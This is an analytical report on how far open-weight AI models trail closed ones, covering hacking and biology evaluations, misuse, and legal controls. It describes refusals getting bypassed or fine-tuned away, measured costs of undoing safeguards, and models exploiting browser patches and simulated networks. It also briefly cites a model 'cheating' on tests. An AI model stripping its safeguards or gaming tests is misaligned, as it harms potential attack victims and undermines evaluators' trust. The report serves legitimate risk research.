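Most estimates of the gap between open and closed models measure how long ago a closed model first matched the best current open one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on one scale. For each open release, Raschka found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released on 4 November 2026, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open model came out in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model by then scored 368.

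Measured this way, the lag grows by one day each day until a stronger open model appears, then falls. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days when DeepSeek-R1 came out and 95 days when Kimi K3 did, so it has not narrowed steadily. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December 2026 with a lag of 175 days.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single index, on which open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch estimates a longer gap for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) compared models on Epoch's cybersecurity index and found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

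The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had estimated a slightly shorter gap in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Its 70 short tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that usually need ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, matched closed models four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it had fewer simulated networks to test on. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

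### Why the estimates differ

Raschka's three months and Barry's six to seven measure different abilities, but open models aren't always further behind in hacking than overall. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, judged the model similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in hacking to one from February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

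Barry's estimate also predates the release of K3.1 Pro's weights, while Raschka's includes that model. K3.1 Pro might not have shortened the hacking gap as much as the overall one, because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability before releasing it.

The estimated gap between open and closed models also depends on which closed models are counted. Raschka counts only those the public can use. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected security teams, so measuring from the announcement gives a longer gap than measuring from a public release. People outside the companies cannot count models that have not been announced.

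Estimates of the gap between open and closed models also depend on the benchmarks used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on tests with secret questions, but by only four to six months on public tests. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without making a model more useful. Closed developers can do this too, so public tests understate the gap only if open developers do it more. Comparisons over several years are also harder because old tests become too easy, so SemiAnalysis divided its history of open and closed models into eras.

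A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. A model four months behind may be far weaker just after such a jump but nearly as good when progress has been slow. Kimi K3, for example, was only 95 days behind overall when its weights came out, yet it did much worse than the best closed models at writing attacks.

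### What the tests of Kimi K3 found

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only part of its weights for each token (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot released the model through its own service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it jointly and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

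One of their tests was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting each one. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making the browser crash. The last is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model until then.

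The other test, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average. The table compares K3 with the best closed models. The ExploitBench average for the closed models comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

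| Measure | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the most reliable models |

The institutes called these results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, they could run only a few tests and had to estimate its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, whereas they had tested other models on a wider range of tasks. "The Last Ones" is also easier than a real network because nobody defends it, the attacker faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a route to the end.

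One complete run in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10% and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI estimated that a run of this length cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, so repeated attempts are affordable. Against a real company, though, each failed attempt would give the defenders a chance to notice the attack.

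The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The table is therefore a fair comparison of ability, but it overstates how much more help a criminal could get from a closed service than from K3.

The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, but Irregular could not verify that K3 solved any of a harder set of challenges.

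### The models before and after it

CAISI has tested Chinese open-weight models since at least September 2025, when it published an assessment of DeepSeek's models. That November, it found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading American ones. It was also only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in hacking and mathematics. Seven months later, GLM-5.2 was much closer to the best closed models.

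Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, four weeks after K3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws and delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in real software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. It did worse than Western models on some other security tests.

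Other testers also saw a large improvement. CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code (reported in 日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, concluded from its own tests that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without help, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

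Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen multi-stage attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. The model refused none of them, completed three at least once and never completed the other ten. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model. In these runs, the model moved between machines, operated remote desktops and repaired its own scripts when they failed.

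Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs that researchers examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training. A model that remembers the original program can spot a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, which would not help it find an unknown flaw in a program it has never seen. Scores on tests built from public code may therefore overstate how well models find new flaws. The closed models Irregular had tested also drew on remembered code, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap between GLM-5.3 and those models.

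*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) tested a more practical use, which was turning published security repairs into attacks. Mozilla develops the Firefox browser in public, so a repair to its source code is visible before users receive the update. An attacker can study the repair to find the flaw, then attack people still running the old version. In a controlled experiment, GLM-5.3 built such attacks for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, and they needed only a single click from the victim. A few weeks before GLM-5.3 appeared, K3 had not fully exploited any of the 41 flaws in its test. The two results come from different browsers and different tests, but they suggest that open models became able to fully exploit browser flaws during the summer.

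AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than its earlier ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi performed about as well as Mythos, a closed model from June, and concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held since July. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Even with a steady gap, the models attackers can download improve as fast as closed models do, several months behind them.

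### Biology

The worry about biology is that a model could guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus or toxin. Some tests of this risk measure how well a model answers difficult questions about laboratory work, and others measure whether people who use a model do better in a real laboratory. Models have done much better on the first kind.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes the largest trial of the second kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

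These percentages represent about nine people in total, far too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The group with AI help did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The safest reading is that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists but may have helped them a little.

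That result does not apply well to the open models of late 2026. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par overall with a closed model from December 2025, which is newer than any model the participants used, and GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro came out after GLM-5.2. The novices' trouble with physical work, such as keeping cells alive and avoiding contamination, should change more slowly than the models. No comparable trial seems to have used a current open-weight model.

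Developers have tested open models directly, though on written and computer-based tasks. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered below its threshold for high risk. It may have slightly increased the biology capabilities already available from open-weight models. Few developers have published this kind of test, and the result doesn't show how dangerous newer and stronger models could be.

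More recently, SaferAI, a non-profit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in "dual-use" biology, meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. This shows that the model will discuss the subject at an advanced level. Hong's trial tried to measure whether a novice could turn such answers into a working pathogen, but the question remains open for models of this strength.

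### Documented misuse

The clearest evidence of harm from open weights concerns image generators. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse material, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted to one dark web forum in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. Offenders could download everything they needed and produce the images offline, where no provider could see them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 model variants fine-tuned to depict particular individuals, nearly all of them women. Users had downloaded them about 15 million times. A closed service could have blocked most requests for such images.

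The evidence for language models is less dramatic. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The malware used an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family to write commands for collecting files and system information from victims' computers. The case is well documented but shows little benefit to the attackers, since any competent hacker could have written the commands in advance. The malware also relied on a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off access.

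More recent events are harder to attribute. Some commentators called October 2026 "Black October" after a wave of critical software flaws came to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialise, and reconsiders whether open models are as safe to release as he had thought. It is not clear from the flaws alone whether people found them with open models, closed models or neither.

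The small number of known cases is weak evidence that misuse is rare, because when someone uses a downloaded model, investigators usually see only the attack, which may carry no sign that a model helped. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that this is why an open model of moderate ability worries him more than a stronger closed one.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already do with other available tools. It is a better guide to whether a developer should release a model than the total harm people do with open models, because people do some harm with any powerful tool. Someone deciding whether to publish GLM-5.3 should estimate how much harm it would add to a world that already has search engines, hacking software, closed AI services and GLM-5.2.

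This comparison often favours openness. The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 used a closed model, so closing every open model would not have prevented it. Commands like those LAMEHUG requested were available from many other sources. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues by the same reasoning that limits on closed models achieve less once open models are nearly as good.

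Comparing a model with what attackers could already use can also count against its release. The right baseline is what an attacker could actually have done the day before the release, and a closed model adds to that only as far as its safeguards allow. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques for getting past GLM-5.3's refusals worked in most of their tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude. If that is typical, GLM-5.3 gave attackers more than a comparison of test scores would suggest, even though closed models with higher scores already existed.

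Small improvements can add up over repeated releases. If each new open model is only slightly better than the last, each developer can correctly say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases attackers have a far better tool than they started with. A developer that considers only its own release will never find the point at which to stop. Comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest rival, would show the accumulated change.

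Open models also help defenders, and any estimate of the harm they cause has to subtract this benefit. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Hugging Face also benefited from using GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. Defenders can run open models on private machines without sending their data to a provider, and AISI uses open weights in some of its safety research.

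These benefits do not necessarily cancel the harm. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a repair, test it and get millions of users to install it, while an attacker needs only one user who has not installed it. In Lee's experiment GLM-5.3 worked from the repairs, so finding and fixing flaws faster also gives attackers more material until the updates reach users. Defenders probably have the advantage in software that updates itself within hours, and attackers in hospital equipment or factory controllers that owners rarely update.

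## Can safeguards survive the release of weights?

Most safeguards on a closed model stop working once its developer publishes the weights. The most durable exception so far is keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Researchers have made this work for biology in small models. When Moonshot tried it for hacking in a very large model, the model kept most of its hacking ability.

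### What disappears and what travels with the weights

The provider of a closed model can refuse customers, monitor them and shut the service down. It can also filter out dangerous questions and answers and correct the model's faults. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall the copies.

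A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, and careful businesses will use them, but anyone running the model can switch them off. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. Most people install security updates for ordinary software because the updates protect them, whereas someone misusing a model benefits from keeping the faulty version.

The safeguards that stay with a released model are those trained into its weights, such as refusals and gaps in the model's knowledge. A developer can also build in a watermark, a hidden pattern that helps investigators identify the model. Trained-in refusals cost little to undo, and Gomes points out that closed models share this weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. Users can also weaken refusals by accident when they adapt a model, and standard tests often miss the change, according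 to research that Özcan and colleagues cite. The tests of Kimi K3 showed that some models lack effective refusals for hacking even before anyone tampers with them.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard built into a model, so a developer can only hope to make this harder. Researchers therefore judge such safeguards by how much further training they withstand.

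### Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens if text about dual-use biology is missing at that stage. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how they filtered the text.

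Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92% of documents that contained too few of them. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then judge the flagged documents by their meaning. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the main model. For most of the training, however, the researchers discarded every flagged document as a precaution. They used the second stage only in the last phase of training, as part of a milder version of the filter.

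The researchers measured the models' knowledge with questions about harmless biology related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that other models could answer from the choices alone. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in unrelated subjects did not fall.

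The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of biology text. Each step adjusts the weights once, based on a batch of examples. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

Even so, the 10,000 steps of training took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost a little over $100 at $3 to $4 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues think the data would be harder to get than the computing power. The harmless documents and questions they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to produce, and text containing real weapons knowledge would be harder to assemble. The difficulty of getting data might stop a small group, but a state weapons programme would already have the documents.

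An attacker may not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage along with each question, the models answered well. A user who supplies the right scientific paper, or lets the model search the web, can therefore make up for some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to find the paper could simply read it. That is more reassuring about experts than about novices, who may need the model to explain what they have found.

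The experiment also used small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of an expensive training run.

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It filtered the training text for hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two did about equally well on biology. This is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien's team removed nearly everything it could find, whereas OpenAI thinned out much of the material, and a model can probably still learn a fact from half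 as many mentions.

Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering is more effective at keeping out knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour. A laboratory technique depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, whereas a model can be abusive without knowing anything in particular.

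### Moonshot's attempt to filter out hacking

Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, provides a rare measurement of how much a filter can remove. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier reports that its ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the text used for mid-training, a stage after pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

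Moonshot removed the security material from both stages for the public version and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. To solve a task, the model had to get its own code running on the target within three attempts. The table gives the results from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

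| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The extra training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 percentage points, and the cuts prevented 9.5 of them, or about a sixth. The effect looks larger when measured by failures, because the released model failed twice as many tasks as the unfiltered one (19% against 9.5%). But an attacker who can choose among many flaws would probably care more about the 81% of tasks that the released model still completed.

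The cuts probably achieved so little for two reasons. Moonshot started from K3, so the model kept anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The general coding tasks probably supplied much of the rest, since a programmer who can work out why a program crashes is part of the way to exploiting the crash. The figures do not show how much each contributed. Filtering from the start of pretraining might remove more, but it might also make the model worse at writing secure code. Casper and colleagues list separating hacking from defensive security as an unsolved problem.

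Maier reports that Moonshot did not want open weights to advance the limit of what AI can do in hacking, and that it considers K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own figures, the cuts also kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. But if attackers can already use DeepSeek's model, the cuts deny them very little. They also make the model weaker for defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help people audit old code that rarely gets a security review, and those people lose the same 9.5 points.

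Only Moonshot has the unfiltered version, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. The comparison also does not measure how much of the lost skill further training would restore.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so many researchers have tried to suppress dangerous knowledge after the model has learned it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, one of the strongest such methods in earlier tests. Circuit breaking changes a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The developer trains the model on harmless and dangerous examples. The training keeps the activations for the harmless examples as they were, but pushes those for the dangerous examples until they are at right angles to the original ones, so that they no longer point even partly in the same direction.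 This is meant to scramble the information that the model would need to answer.

Latent adversarial training can strengthen this method. During training, researchers disturb the model's activations in whatever way best brings back the unwanted answers, and train the model to avoid those answers anyway. A related method, TAR, simulates tampering during training so that the finished model will resist actual tampering.

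Developers of such defences often report that they withstand hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Outside tests have found them much weaker. Casper and colleagues put the best results in these tests at several hundred training steps, and say that many methods fail within dozens. One step can cover many examples, so the figures do not show exactly how exaggerated the developers' claims were. Methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. O'Brien's team left TAR out of its comparison because the method was resource-intensive and delicate, and because outside tests had found that it had limited resistance to hostile training and damaged the model.

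One reason for the discrepancy is that designers mostly train and test against the kinds of tampering they have thought of, while an attacker can try others. Another is that training after pretraining tends to leave the underlying knowledge in place and change only how readily the model uses it. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking quickly became ineffective after ordinary further training on text unrelated to biology, while the filtered models were unaffected. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own documents could therefore remove the protection by accident.

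The main weakness of filtering alone was that models could still use dangerous passages that the researchers supplied. Adding circuit breaking made filtered models much worse at this, but the combination still failed when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the passages. The researchers also tried mixing deliberately false biology into the training text. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made them better at guessing the answers.

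As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no study that had thoroughly compared all the main kinds of tamper-resistant training. They suggest applying these methods for longer, during pretraining, or against a wider range of tampering. They also acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits to what any method can remove once a model has learned it.

### Testing the worst case before release

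A developer can assume that its safeguards will fail and measure what the model could do without them. OpenAI did this by training copies of gpt-oss to be dangerous. In July 2025, it delayed the model's release to run more safety tests. Wallace and colleagues based the training on a hypothetical attacker who had technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch.

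The results show that testing only the released version is misleading. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The copy trained on biology did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. But the copy was still worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as OpenAI's closed model o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1.

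Training for hacking made little difference. The copy practised on 264 security puzzles, but its improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. It could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability in biology or hacking. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

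Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not restore the documents OpenAI had filtered out. But they gave rival open models no such training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI judged its own model against its own standard, without outside oversight. They also report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals appeared after its release. OpenAI had assumed from the start that people would remove the refusals, so this is less damaging than it sounds. The more serious problem is that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of that release without presenting comparable tests. A year later, Casper and colleagues knew of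 no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported tests of hostile fine-tuning before release.

Such a test does not make a model safer. The result supported releasing gpt-oss because even its most dangerous version was fairly weak. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High level. The same test on a stronger model might give its developer a reason not to release it.

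### What a developer can certify

A developer can still change its mind before it publishes a model's weights, and some forms of partial release give it more time to do so. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave it up to twelve days to watch how people used the model. A developer could also keep part of the model on its own servers, but attackers have easily reconstructed the missing parts of small models, and nobody knows how well this would protect large ones. Encrypting a model so that it runs without revealing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, tens of thousands of times fewer than K3 has.

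Once a model's weights are public, only some of its developer's claims about safety remain meaningful. The developer can describe the filters and monitoring on its own service, but those do not apply to downloaded copies. It can report how often the model refused harmful requests at release, but this is little guide to how modified versions will behave. A statement about what the developer removed from the training data remains true, although others may train the model on that material later.

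The strongest safety claim for an open-weight model is that it lacks a dangerous ability even after a serious attempt to bring it out. O'Brien and colleagues warn that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, because a better attacker might get more out of the model. The claim also weakens with time, since training methods and tools improve while the published weights stay the same. A certificate should therefore state the date, the budget, the kinds of tampering tried and the score reached, and should not state that the model "cannot" do something.

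For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot can certify that it removed security data from two stages of training and that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in its test. To provide any evidence about the worst case, it would have to train the released model to hack as well as possible, then report the score and the cost of that training. A government could make such a report a condition of release, but the report would still not measure what a more determined attacker could do a year later.

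## Can governments restrict the release or use of weights by law?

A government can restrict the release of weights by developers who work in its country, because it can refuse them a licence or fine them before they publish. Other governments can restrict only what people within their reach do with the copies. Chinese companies published the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so the Chinese government had the more useful power. In October it proposed to license exports of the largest models while letting companies publish them almost automatically. American officials threatened Chinese developers for much of the second half of the year, but by early December they do not seem to have barred the public from using any published model.

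### What China proposed in October 2026

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering controls on AI models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, compared the idea with the American controls on Anthropic a month earlier. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese officials had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

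On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue, in Announcement No. 48 (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. Companies could not export 14 of these at all, and would need a licence to export the other 26.

The entry that matters most for open weights restricts the core technology of the largest models. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the annex, reports that a model falls under it if it meets any one of three tests:

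- its developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (another word for weights)
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The compute test uses the same threshold as ECCN 4E091, the American category for closed models. Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model meets it, since only the developer knows how much computing went into training. Anyone with the weights can check the model's size, but size is a crude measure. A developer could stay under the size threshold by training a model with 1.9 trillion weights, although a good enough model would still be covered because of its rank.

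The ranking test can change a model's status without any change to the model. Suppose a model with one trillion weights, trained with 5×10^25 operations, ranks ninth in the world in March. Exporting it would then require a licence. If four better models appear by June, it drops to thirteenth and no longer needs one. China's ranking test measures ability directly, whereas the moving threshold in the American rule depended on training compute. But it is hard to decide which evaluations count, because a model can lead on one and trail on another, as GLM-5.3 did on hacking tests.

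Other entries concern a model's training data or its use. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, the draft would ban exports of large models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. It would also ban exports of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

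Two entries in the draft deal with hacking. One would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other would restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. A general-purpose model may be able to do both. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so it might need an export licence for that reason alone. If a model that can write attacks also counted as malicious-code technology, its developer could not lawfully export it at all. Whether these entries cover general models or only specialised tools would affect safety more than the choice between two trillion weights and three, but the commerce ministry's published explanation does not make this clear.

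### Applying the draft to a model of 2.8 trillion weights

A new model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the two-trillion threshold and count as restricted, whatever its training compute or rank. Whether its developer needed a licence would depend on how the developer offered the model abroad. The ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that the deciding point is whether restricted technology moves out of China. The table applies the spokesperson's examples to such a model.

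| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls on model exports |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Covered, but may get an automatic licence |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Covered, and needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Covered, but may get an automatic licence |
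| Supplies a copy after publication | Outside the controls |

In his June letter to Anthropic, Lutnick treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. The Chinese ministry treats it as a service because the weights stay where they are. The ministry's interpretation of "export" is easier to defend, and it suits Chinese companies that want foreign customers. It is also reasonable on safety grounds, since the developer keeps control of the model.

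The ministry promises a procedure that lets companies publish weights almost as soon as they file. The draft still treats posting weights publicly as an export that the state may license, whereas American law stops controlling weights once they are published. Beijing would therefore keep the legal means to stop a release, even if officials rarely used it.

That opportunity ends once the weights are published. The announcement does not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot published K3's weights in July, so the draft would not apply to them. It published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, after the announcement. Extra training does not by itself change the number of weights, so K3.1 Pro should still have been above the size threshold, and Moonshot should have had to register before releasing it. The October reports of completed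 registrations named other companies, and it is unclear whether Moonshot registered.

The exclusion also gives developers a way round the licence requirement. A company that could not get permission to install its weights at a bank in Singapore might get an automatic licence to publish them, and the bank could then download them. The American rule on closed models gave developers the same incentive to publish. China's ministry could prevent this by withholding the automatic licence from a particular release, but it has not explained when it would do so.

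It is less clear how the rules would apply to a private version of a published model. If a Chinese company fine-tunes K3 and sells the result to one foreign customer, the original weights are public but the new ones are not. BIS had settled the equivalent case with a limit on the amount of additional training. The general terms of the Chinese announcement include no such limit, so the final catalogue would need to address this case.

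### Registration, and what DeepSeek and MiniMax obtained

Most of the proposal is still a draft, but one duty took effect on the day of publication. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register on a commerce ministry website. The duty applies to selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of its Chinese owner to a foreigner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must also register deals they had begun but not completed.

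They have to give details of themselves and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. These requirements suit a sale to a known customer better than an open release, where the developer charges nothing and does not know who will download the model. The main items do not include test results or safeguards, so a ministry that relied on the form alone would learn that a company planned to publish a model, but not whether the model could help someone attack a hospital's computers.

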